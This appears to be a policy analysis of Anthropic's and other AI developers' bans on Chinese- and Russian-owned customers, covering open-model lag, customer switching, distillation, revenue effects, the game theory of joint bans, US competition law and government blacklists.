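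A company in Beijing is outside the regions that OpenAI and Anthropic support. In May 2026 it could not legitimately use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, but it could download Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, or 7.8 points lower. Anthropic's ownership rule barred the company's subsidiary in Singapore from using Claude Opus 4.7, which scores 156.2. OpenAI had no ownership test, so the subsidiary could use GPT-5.5 Pro and, by this measure, lost nothing.

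Companies may notice differences between models that a single score doesn't capture. A team that has built its software around Claude has to rewrite and test it to switch models, and Claude may be better at that team's particular task. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5 Pro. But the comparison still shows that a foreign subsidiary loses little under an ownership rule if it can use a rival model of similar quality.

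#### Newer estimates of the lag

Epoch AI had not published a newer general estimate by late November 2026, but its *Open-weight models* lists later estimates for particular skills. The table includes results from AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. For CAISI's result, the lag is the time from the release of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched to the release of GLM-5.2.

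| Estimate | Skill | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

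Most newer estimates are longer than four months, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the general gap has grown. In hacking, AISI found that the gap has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured for earlier open models.

The true gap may be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's general estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. According to the analysis, private tests may also overstate the gap, because people who run them on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and these companies may run the models less well than their makers do.

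#### What a delay is worth

A four-month lag means that an excluded customer can get an open model as good as today's best closed model in about four months, but the closed models will have improved by then. How much this matters depends on the work. A payroll company loses nothing if an open model already writes its software well. A few months can be decisive for someone trying to break into a computer system, because the defenders may use the better model to find and fix the weakness first.

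Open models are already good enough for some harmful work. Epoch AI reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A hacking group that loses its Claude account can download that model instead. Closed models are still better at harder attacks. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

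The lag also depends partly on how well developers prevent distillation. If a Chinese laboratory improves an open-weight model by training it on Claude's answers, everyone who downloads the model benefits, including companies that never had a Claude account. One successful distillation campaign can therefore undo some of the effect of closing thousands of accounts.

### Evidence that customers switch

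Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, drew enormous attention, but in their view nobody used it for economically valuable work. An excluded company therefore had much better substitutes in late 2026 than it would have had when Anthropic announced the ownership rule.

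The most specific figures on switching come from Russia. CNews reports that Chinese models' share of requests on Kodik, an AI platform run by the Russian company ArchiTech AI, rose from 15.4% in May 2026 to 38% in November. More than half of MWS AI's clients plan to use Chinese open models more over the next three months, according to Sostav's *90% россиян могли потерять доступ к Claude* (2026). Alexander Danilov, founder of Nodul, a Russian platform for building AI agents, explained that companies don't want to rely on technology that a geopolitical decision could take away at any moment.

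All three companies could profit from a move to Chinese models. ArchiTech AI sells access to an AI platform, Danilov's customers need models to run their agents, and MWS AI can sell help to companies that want to switch systems. Their figures also describe their own customers, who may differ from Russian businesses in general.

The Kodik figure is a share of requests, so it could rise even if use of Chinese models didn't grow. Out of every 1,000 requests in May, 154 went to Chinese models and 846 to others. If the 154 stayed constant while the 846 fell to 251, the Chinese share would reach 38%. That would mean people had stopped using American models on the platform without replacing them. More likely, at least some of them switched, but ArchiTech AI's percentages don't show how many.

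It is also unclear whether Anthropic caused the change. The increase is measured from six months before the new policy took effect, and Danilov said that Russian companies were already switching and that the policy would only speed this up. Price is another likely reason, as he estimated that DeepSeek's Flash model costs several times less to use than Claude Sonnet. Companies that would have switched for the price anyway lost little because of the ban.

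### Do the bans help rival models or hold them back?

The argument that bans help rivals is that every company Anthropic turns away is a potential customer for DeepSeek or Moonshot, and its payments and feedback can help them improve their models. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that cutting non-Americans off from Anthropic's latest models only draws the world's attention to Chinese open-source alternatives. Lo was writing about the US government's order of June 2026, which affected customers everywhere outside the United States. An ownership rule affects far fewer customers, so it should draw less attention to those alternatives.

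The ownership rule may have pushed almost no companies inside China toward Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic already excluded those companies by location, and Chinese developers were competing for their business long before September 2025. The rule mainly adds foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to the customers those developers could win, and these subsidiaries can often use other American models. The argument that bans push customers toward Chinese developers is stronger for Russia, where excluded companies have fewer strong domestic models and may come to depend on Chinese ones.

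The opposing argument is that access to American models helps Chinese developers train their own. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, US export controls have left Chinese developers with a large and growing shortage of computing power. Training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, can save some of the computing that a laboratory would otherwise need to produce good training examples. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both have an interest in this view,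 since Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and the White House defends the export controls.

Researchers at DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, reportedly estimated internally that closing every distillation channel could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models from 3–6 months to about nine. CafeF attributes this to the technology publication The Information, so it is a second-hand account of an unpublished estimate. It is still more persuasive than Anthropic's claim, because DeepSeek's researchers had little reason to exaggerate their dependence on American models to each other. An extra three to six months would also increase the losses of other excluded customers, many of whom rely on Chinese models.

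The bans are unlikely to close every channel. Uren (2026) argues this in the title *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and the replacement of banned accounts supports the argument. Laboratories can also train on the outputs of open-weight models without an account, though these models are weaker teachers than the best closed ones. Meta released one such open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 and openly described using distillation to train it.

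Chinese companies are also adapting. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are hiring specialists in fields such as medicine, law and finance to write questions and training data, CafeF reports. This is slower and more expensive than collecting answers from Claude, but it gives the companies their own data. In a few years, they may depend less on American models than they would have without the restrictions.

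Blocking distillation probably slows Chinese laboratories by some months, while turning away ordinary customers gives them a modest amount of extra business. The ownership rule accounts for only part of any delay. Anthropic already forbade all customers to train competing models on Claude, and the protections that seem to have worked since September 2026 target suspicious behaviour and false accounts rather than ownership.

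Epoch AI's general estimates can't yet show how much effect blocking distillation has. The lag grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but the Alibaba campaign was under way during part of that time, and Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their stronger protections only afterwards. Even if the lag reaches nine months in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from blocking distillation, because a new US rule also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad on 19 November 2026.

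## What the bans cost and why developers adopt them

A developer that refuses customers loses the revenue they would have brought in. In September 2025 an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would affect revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). A year later, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share offering that customers who broke its rules had provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That share is much larger in dollars than the executive's figure, but it measures revenue Anthropic received from those customers rather than the ownership rule's expected effect on revenue.

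### What the two revenue figures measure

The executive was forecasting the sales Anthropic would lose by turning away companies with owners in China and other unsupported regions. The quoted remark didn't include a time period. If the executive meant $100–300 million a year, the loss would have been about 2–7% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was $4.6 billion according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The actual loss was probably smaller at first, because companies such as Ant Financial kept using Claude.

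Anthropic had already received the 5–7% of revenue that came from flagged customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) says Anthropic identified these customers as using its products "in violation of usage policies or commercial terms". Vedomosti calculated that they paid $1.66–2.33 billion of Anthropic's nine-month revenue of $33.242 billion.

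The figure would also include an American business that resold Claude without approval, so it is not an estimate of sales to China or Russia. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, an article from the financial weekly Barron's, says the figure probably includes AI laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. *Claude封号简史* (2026), from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, asserts that Chinese users obviously contributed a large part of the money but gives no breakdown.

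Anthropic warned that tighter enforcement could affect its revenue and growth. It would lose up to 7% of its revenue if it closed all these accounts and none of the customers returned legitimately. Some could return, since the American reseller can apply for approval.

The effect is hard to see in Anthropic's results so far. Vedomosti reports that the company tightened its checks in August and September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue still rose 47% from the previous quarter, to about $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). EconoTimes mentions revenue reductions of about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but these came from new model pricing and contractual discounts.

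The lost profit is also smaller than the lost revenue, because answering a customer's requests uses computing power. Anthropic spent roughly $14 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first nine months of 2026, or about 42 cents for every dollar of revenue, based on figures from Israel National News. Closing an account saves much less than 42 cents per dollar of lost revenue, because some of the computing goes into training models and Anthropic has promised to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. A ban therefore costs Anthropic most when the freed computers would stand idle, and may cost almost nothing when other customers are waiting for the same capacity.

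The prospectus is a better source than an unnamed executive because US securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements in its prospectus. Vedomosti dates the offering to 9 November, but Anthropic (2026) states that its registration became effective on 18 November and that its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic announced on 20 November that the offering had closed. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) supports the later dates. The reported size varies because the underwriters used an option to buy more shares, which raised the total from 980 million shares for $81.3 billion to 1.127 billion for about $93.5 billion.

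### Security and distillation as motives

Anthropic's stated concern about security predates both the ownership rule and the share offering. TMTPost traces it to essays by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. In October 2024 he warned that advanced AI could serve surveillance and the manipulation of information, and in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he argued for limits on the spread of the technology. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked him whether a year at the Chinese company Baidu had shaped his view of China. He said it was not the main reason and he worried more about mass surveillance and invasions of privacy. Because he took this position as early as 2024, a wish to please investors in 2026 is unlikely to be his only motive.

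Yet in February 2025, Amodei described a narrower policy on the ChinaTalk podcast. He said AI companies could serve China through an API for beneficial work such as drug development and energy production, while restricting military and other high-risk uses. Seven months later, Anthropic extended its ban to a Chinese-owned drug company in Singapore. The change makes sense if Anthropic had decided it couldn't reliably tell civilian from military customers. Semafor cites a Wall Street Journal report that many Chinese companies were helping the army adopt advanced technology, including for underwater drones and combat decisions. The report supports Anthropic's concern about private companies but doesn't show that those companies used Claude.

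Distillation explains Anthropic's enforcement in 2026 better than it explains the ownership rule. On 13 October, according to TMTPost, Anthropic described a two-stage system that looks for requests typical of distillation and, by Anthropic's own figure, wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of the requests it checks. The company had closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their starting. Such a system costs money to build and run, which suggests that Anthropic takes distillation seriously, but the system doesn't depend on who owns the customer.

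According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus warns that distillation could let competitors launch cheaper products, which is a commercial risk, and reproduce Claude's abilities without its safety controls, which is a security risk. Distillation can cause both harms at once, so Anthropic's efforts to prevent it don't show which one matters more to the company.

### Washington, investors and rivals

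A developer may also refuse Chinese customers to improve its standing with the US government. Anthropic has reason to worry about its own standing. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company warned in its IPO prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026) reports.

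The ownership rule came five months before the president's order, so it can't have been a response to the order. The rule didn't win Anthropic lasting goodwill, if that was its aim. The order better explains the stricter enforcement that followed. Zhou reports that the prospectus lists regulatory action, harm to the company's reputation and lost business as possible results if Anthropic fails, or is seen to fail, to prevent foreign state actors from misusing its technology. A company that expects to be held responsible for such failures has reason to refuse a doubtful customer, even one that is probably harmless.

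The evidence for investor scrutiny is mostly the timing. Anthropic introduced the stricter checks shortly before it published its prospectus on 26 October. Timofey Voronin, who studies technology strategy at Moscow State University, suggested to Vedomosti that Anthropic gave up this "grey" revenue because investors might have reacted badly to a company breaking its own rules. Voronin is an outsider, but Kommersant attributed a similar explanation to Anthropic itself.

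Investors could equally have objected to the lost sales. After reading about both the violators and the enforcement, they paid $83 a share, more than the $70–78 that Anthropic had originally sought. The disclosure did not prevent this higher price, but nobody knows what investors would have paid if Anthropic had kept the violators as customers. The new shareholders also have little power to reverse the policy if they think it too expensive, because the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Mint.

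Commercial rivalry is a plausible motive for refusing some companies. A Chinese group that sells coding software competes with Claude Code, and losing Claude could make its product worse or more expensive to build. But Anthropic also refuses Chinese-owned companies that don't compete with it, such as a payroll firm, and gives up their fees. Rivalry can therefore explain at most part of the rule. Profit could still explain the rest if the rule earns Anthropic something from Washington or investors that is worth more than those fees.

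### Why a developer hesitates to ban customers alone

Developers that sell similar models face a free-rider problem. In a hypothetical example, developers A and B each earn $10 million a year in profit from customers controlled by adversary states. If only A bans these customers, B gains $8 million of A's lost profit, and the other $2 million disappears because some customers choose an open-weight model. Each developer also values keeping AI away from these customers, at $1 million a year if only one developer bans them, since most can switch, and at $12 million if both do. The table shows each developer's profit plus this benefit, in millions of dollars a year.

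| | B keeps selling | B bans |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps selling | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 19, B gets 1 |
| A bans | A gets 1, B gets 19 | A gets 12, B gets 12 |

Both developers would rather ban together (12 each) than sell together (10 each). But if B bans, A can raise its result from 12 to 19 by selling. If B sells, A gets 10 by selling and only 1 by banning. Selling is better for A in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both sell.

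More generally, let *r* be a developer's profit from the excluded customers, *s* the profit it gains when its rival bans alone, *d* the value it places on a lone ban's effect and *D* the value it places on a joint ban's effect. Both developers prefer a joint ban to both selling when *D* > *r*, but each will keep to the ban without outside pressure only when *D* > *r* + *s* + *d*. In the example, these thresholds are 10 and 19, so if *D* is between them, both developers want the joint ban but each would gain by breaking it.

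Anthropic banned Chinese-owned companies on its own, contrary to this reasoning. One explanation is that a developer may gain something else from a ban, such as trust in Washington or among its staff. If that gain is worth more than $9 million to A, A does better by banning whatever B does. Anthropic may also have expected to lose little. CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* reports that Nicholas Cook, the lawyer who commented on the rule in 2025, thought its immediate commercial effect might be modest because Chinese groups were already choosing locally developed AI.

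Anthropic is less willing to act alone when doing so would hurt it more. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow the development of its models only if the whole industry does. Giving up a few percent of revenue hurts the company much less than letting a rival build a better model first.

Good open-weight models weaken the case even for a joint ban. If excluded customers can download a close substitute, a joint ban denies them less, and *D* might fall from 12 to 8. Both developers would then do better by selling. A third developer that stayed outside the ban would have a similar effect, because the customers could buy from it.

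A and B might still keep a joint ban going if each expected the other to respond to cheating by immediately resuming sales too. This requires each to notice the other's cheating. Published rules are easy to compare, but a private contract with a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could go unnoticed for years. A binding promise to each other could solve the problem, but US competition law makes such a promise risky.

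### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it doesn't apply to a company that decides by itself whom to serve. The Supreme Court confirmed this freedom in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), though a company with monopoly power can sometimes violate another section of the Act by refusing to deal. Anthropic has several strong competitors, so an excluded customer would struggle to show that Anthropic has monopoly power.

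Courts treat a group boycott, in which competitors agree to refuse the same customers, much more severely than one company's refusal. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was unlawful and would have been even if the copying had been illegal. AI developers who jointly refused to serve laboratories accused of distilling their models would be in a similar position, because they too would be punishing alleged copiers themselves instead of going to court.

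Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), courts have automatically condemned group boycotts mainly when powerful firms cut off a competitor from something it needs to compete. In other cases, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. A joint ban on Chinese AI laboratories would therefore be riskier than one on Chinese-owned payroll firms, because the laboratories compete with the developers.

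Citing national security might not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers would have to show that their agreement helped competition, for example by protecting investment in new models. If they lost, a private plaintiff could recover three times its damages.

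Whether the Sherman Act covers a joint refusal also depends partly on where the customer is. Under a 1982 statute, the Act generally does not apply to export trade unless the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on commerce within the United States or on an American exporter's business. A joint refusal to serve a firm in Singapore might therefore fall outside the Act. But the ownership rule also excludes Chinese-owned companies operating in California, and a joint refusal to serve them would directly affect American commerce.

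Developers may lawfully adopt the same rule independently. If OpenAI read Anthropic's policy and decided for its own reasons to copy it, there would be no agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove a conspiracy. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to present facts that suggest an agreement to begin a case. Courts look for further signs of an agreement, such as secret meetings or decisions that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

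If a lone ban loses money, as in the payoff table, a plaintiff can argue that two developers would not both have adopted one unless they had secretly agreed to. Each developer would therefore want records of its own reasons, such as a distillation campaign it had suffered or pressure from its investors. Business ties between developers complicate this by giving them more chances to discuss customers. Google and Microsoft both build AI models, sell Claude through their clouds and bought non-voting Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, so they have legitimate reasons to talk to Anthropic often.

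Developers take less legal risk by sharing information about customers than by agreeing on how to treat them. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information that helped them detect fraudulent orders, because each still decided for itself whether to supply a customer. OpenAI's warning to Anthropic about repeat offenders is similar, as long as Anthropic decides for itself what to do about the accounts. Developers may also lobby the government together for a legal ban, since competition law generally protects joint petitions even when the petitioners hope to profit. These precedents concern dresses, stationery and cement, so it is uncertain how a court would apply them to AI models.

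### Objections to the bans

Critics can call the ownership rule protectionism presented as security. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said in September 2025 that he was not familiar with the rule. He added that China opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of science, technology and trade, CNA reported. CNA's report quotes no affected company. The Chinese laboratories that the US government later accused of distillation did not answer reporters' questions about the accusations.

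The charge of protectionism has some force, because Anthropic itself listed competition from Chinese companies among its concerns, and its rule has no exemption for customers who can show that their work is harmless. But protectionism usually keeps foreign products out of the home market, and Anthropic's rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from selling AI in the United States. The charge fits better when the excluded company competes with Anthropic. A narrower rule that let a Chinese-owned hospital apply for access would be easier to defend as a security measure, although Anthropic would have to verify what the hospital did with Claude.

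Another objection is that the burden falls on people who have nothing to do with armies or spies. A military laboratory can run an open-weight model on its own computers, while a schoolteacher in Chengdu may not know how. Anthropic has also given such users confusing signals. TMTPost reports that Claude added a simplified Chinese interface, and that its payment page accepted UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and listed China as a billing region, even though the service remained closed to China. A user there could easily have taken these features as an invitation, but they don't show that Anthropic was seeking customers in China, since people in Singapore also use simplified Chinese and UnionPay cards exist outside China.

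Dissidents may lose more than other users. A journalist in Moscow who wants help analysing leaked documents is excluded along with the officials she is investigating. A Chinese activist writing about forbidden subjects could turn to open-weight models, but many of the strongest come from China, where developers work under state censorship, so these may be poor substitutes. A developer could reply that it has no safe way to exempt dissidents. It would have to ask people to prove that they oppose their government, and the police could use a stolen list of those who did to identify them.

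That reply doesn't apply to dissidents who have left their country. Anthropic's rules let an exile in Vilnius use Claude, but she may fail its identity check if her government has refused to renew her passport and she has no Lithuanian driving licence.

As written, Anthropic's ban depends on a customer's location and ownership, not political opinions, though some critics may see such bans as making political loyalty a condition of service. Under the ban, a Chinese engineer in Toronto who supports the Communist Party may use Claude at an independent Canadian company, but a dissident who owns a company in Shanghai may not.

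The worry is more serious when a developer depends on a government's goodwill. Reuters reports that Anthropic warned investors about how changes in the government's view of the company could affect it. A developer in that position could try to please an administration by refusing customers the administration dislikes, including domestic ones. Contract terms that let the developer end service without giving a reason would make this easy. Such refusals would be easier to detect if the developer published its criteria for exclusion and gave each excluded customer a specific reason, though a developer that closes accounts for espionage would still need to keep some of its evidence secret.

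## How company bans fit with government blacklists

The US government keeps several blacklists, which restrict different kinds of dealings with the companies on them. The Pentagon formally named Alibaba a Chinese military company in June 2026, but this does not stop an American developer from selling Alibaba access to an AI model. Anthropic's ownership rule, which took effect nine months earlier, bars Alibaba's foreign subsidiaries from using Claude.

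### What each US list restricts

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people who may not receive certain American goods, software and technology without a licence. The restriction still applies after an item leaves the United States, so a dealer in Malaysia also needs a licence to pass an American chip on to a listed company in Beijing.

This system does not cover hosted models well, because the customer receives only answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs the list, does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). On that view, Anthropic would not need a licence to let a listed company use Claude, although Anthropic's own rules might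 forbid it. One exception is a separate Commerce rule that requires a licence to support military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia and several other countries, because support can include services.

The Treasury Department's blocking sanctions go further because they cover services as well as goods. When the Treasury blocks a company, Americans must freeze any of its property they hold and may not do business with it. Anthropic therefore could not lawfully sell a blocked company a Claude subscription, even though a subscription doesn't transfer the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud-based services.

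The emergency-powers law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and a blocked customer might still argue that Claude's answers qualify. But the Treasury limits this exemption to materials that already exist, and Claude writes its answers only after the customer asks.

Under the Treasury's 50% rule, a company is blocked if blocked parties together own at least half of it, even if the Treasury has never named it. Control through a smaller stake does not make a company blocked under the rule. A developer can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know who owned its customer, so it has a strong reason to check.

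The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of a defence law, covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States and that the Pentagon believes contribute to China's military or defence industry (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms*). It grew from roughly 130 companies to 188 in June 2026. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that a ban on direct defence contracts with the listed companies began on 30 June. The list does not restrict what those companies may buy.

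### The Affiliates Rule

For years, a company on the Entity List could receive restricted goods through a subsidiary that Commerce had not listed. BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic announced its ownership rule. Entity List restrictions would automatically apply to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20% would together reach the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

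The Affiliates Rule and Anthropic's ownership rule cover different companies. In the table, "listed" means on the Entity List.

| Company | Anthropic's ownership rule | Affiliates Rule, when in force |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore firm, 60% owned by a listed Beijing company | Covered | Covered |
| Singapore firm, 60% owned by an unlisted Beijing company | Covered | Not covered |
| Singapore firm, 50% owned by a listed Beijing company that does not control it | Not covered | Covered |
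| Singapore firm, 40% owned by a listed Beijing company that picks its board | Probably covered | Not covered |
| California firm, 60% owned by a listed Beijing company | Covered | Not covered |

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The United States then suspended it for a year under a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the suspension would end on 9 November 2026 unless it was extended.

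On 9 November 2026, BIS published an extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension through 10 January 2027, without changing the rule itself, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports that the two governments had agreed in September to extend their truce to the same date. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. In the meantime, companies on the Entity List remain restricted, but their unlisted subsidiaries don't inherit the restrictions.

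Even if the rule returns, it will change who the Entity List covers but not what the list restricts. Suppliers would then need a licence to send restricted chips to the first Singapore firm in the table. But Anthropic would need a licence to give the firm access to Claude only if Commerce treated that access as an export.

### How a private ban differs from a listing

A government listing is harder to impose than a private ban, but it binds far more sellers. The table compares Anthropic's ownership rule with the three US lists.

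| | Anthropic's ownership rule | Entity List | Treasury blocking | Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ownership or control from an unsupported region | Activities against US security or foreign policy, or a significant risk of them | Grounds set by each sanctions programme, such as hacking or support for an army | Ties to China's military or a contribution to its defence industry |
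| Evidence | A reasonable belief on Anthropic's part | Specific facts, as judged by a committee of several departments | Reason to believe, sometimes based on secret evidence | The Pentagon's own assessment |
| Notice and appeal | Sometimes no warning; internal appeal, then arbitration for businesses | Public notice, usually without warning; request for removal | Public notice, usually without warning; petition or lawsuit | Public notice; request for reconsideration or lawsuit |
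| Reach | Anthropic's services | Items under US export rules, from any supplier | Nearly all dealings with Americans | Pentagon contracts |
| Penalty for a violation | Loss of the account | Fines, or prison for wilful violations | Fines, or prison for wilful violations | No general penalty for private trade |
| Speed | Hours or days once Anthropic identifies the customer | Often months | Often months | Usually a yearly update |
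| Reversal | Anthropic's decision | Unanimous vote of the committee | Treasury's decision or a court order | Pentagon's decision or a court order |

A blacklisted company can sometimes win in court. In 2021, a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's designation of the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier version of the programme because the evidence was weak, and the Pentagon withdrew it. A company that Anthropic refuses has much less chance of winning, because Anthropic may end its contract without giving a reason. Entity List designations are also harder to challenge, since US law leaves courts little room to review Commerce's decisions.

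The government can take a long time to blacklist a company. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling chips to China, before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after lawmakers had criticised the delay. Anthropic can close a suspicious account within hours, but the customer may be able to use ChatGPT the same day, whereas Megaspeed's listing restricts every supplier of American chips.

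### Gaps that a ban can fill

Ant Financial's use of Claude through its Singapore entity is the best example of how private bans can complement government lists, because it broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly no American law. Ant was still using Claude months after Anthropic introduced the rule, though, so the rule did not stop such use right away.

A ban can also cover a company that no official has investigated. If a group in Shanghai sets up a subsidiary in Dubai, the subsidiary is ineligible for Claude from its first day. Anthropic only has to find out who owns it, whereas the Commerce Department would have to find the subsidiary and build a case before listing it.

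The Affiliates Rule would narrow this gap for chips, but it wouldn't cover subsidiaries of unlisted Chinese companies. Most Chinese companies are on none of the lists, so Anthropic's rule mostly excludes customers the government has never singled out. Those who accept Anthropic's argument that Beijing can put pressure on any Chinese company will think excluding them fills a gap, while others may think it goes beyond what security requires.

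### Alibaba's listing and Anthropic's accusation

Developers could help officials decide whom to list. They can see which accounts work together and what users ask for, and a committee that needs specific facts could use such records. Anthropic's letter accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of extracting Claude's abilities looks like an example, because Anthropic sent it to two senators on 10 June 2026, two days after the Pentagon listed Alibaba.

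The dates make it very unlikely that the accusation led to the listing. Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Alibaba and others to list of firms* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had already put Alibaba on a version of the list posted in February, and that Alibaba threatened legal action at the time, saying it was not a military company. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* reports that the Pentagon withdrew that version within minutes without explanation. The campaign that Anthropic described began later, on 22 April. Anthropic had made earlier public accusations on 23 February, but these came ten days after the February list and named three other laboratories.

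The Pentagon also gave a different reason, that Alibaba supported China's defence industry through its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (AP, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding*, 2026). It gave the same reason for listing the carmaker BYD, which Anthropic had not accused of anything. Alibaba's listing may have encouraged Anthropic to send its letter when it did, but there is no evidence of that either.

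The US agencies' September 2026 advisory on distillation, which followed lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic, is a better example of developers influencing the government. The advisory placed no legal restrictions on the six companies the agencies accused, including Alibaba, but officials could use the same evidence to justify blacklisting any of them.

### Do bans let governments wait?

A private ban can also reduce the pressure for a law. A senator who believes that Anthropic already refuses Chinese subsidiaries may think it less urgent to regulate access to hosted models. Without a law, the government would avoid a dispute with China while the developer bore the cost. This would be worse for security than a law if other developers kept selling to the same subsidiaries.

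There is no good evidence that a developer's ban has delayed a US rule. The Affiliates Rule has been suspended for more than a year while Anthropic's ownership rule has stayed in force, as one would expect if the private rule were replacing the public one. But the trade truce is enough to explain the suspension, and Anthropic's ban doesn't apply to the chips and other goods that the Affiliates Rule mainly covers.

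Anthropic has lobbied for more regulation, and it called for strong export controls when it announced the ownership rule. Its ban could make a law more likely by showing that a developer can give up these customers and still grow quickly.

### When a ban conflicts with official policy

While Anthropic was refusing Chinese companies, the Commerce Department was approving chip sales to some of them. As of 11 May 2026, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. About a quarter were for Tencent (150,000) and Alibaba (75,000). Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list since 2025.

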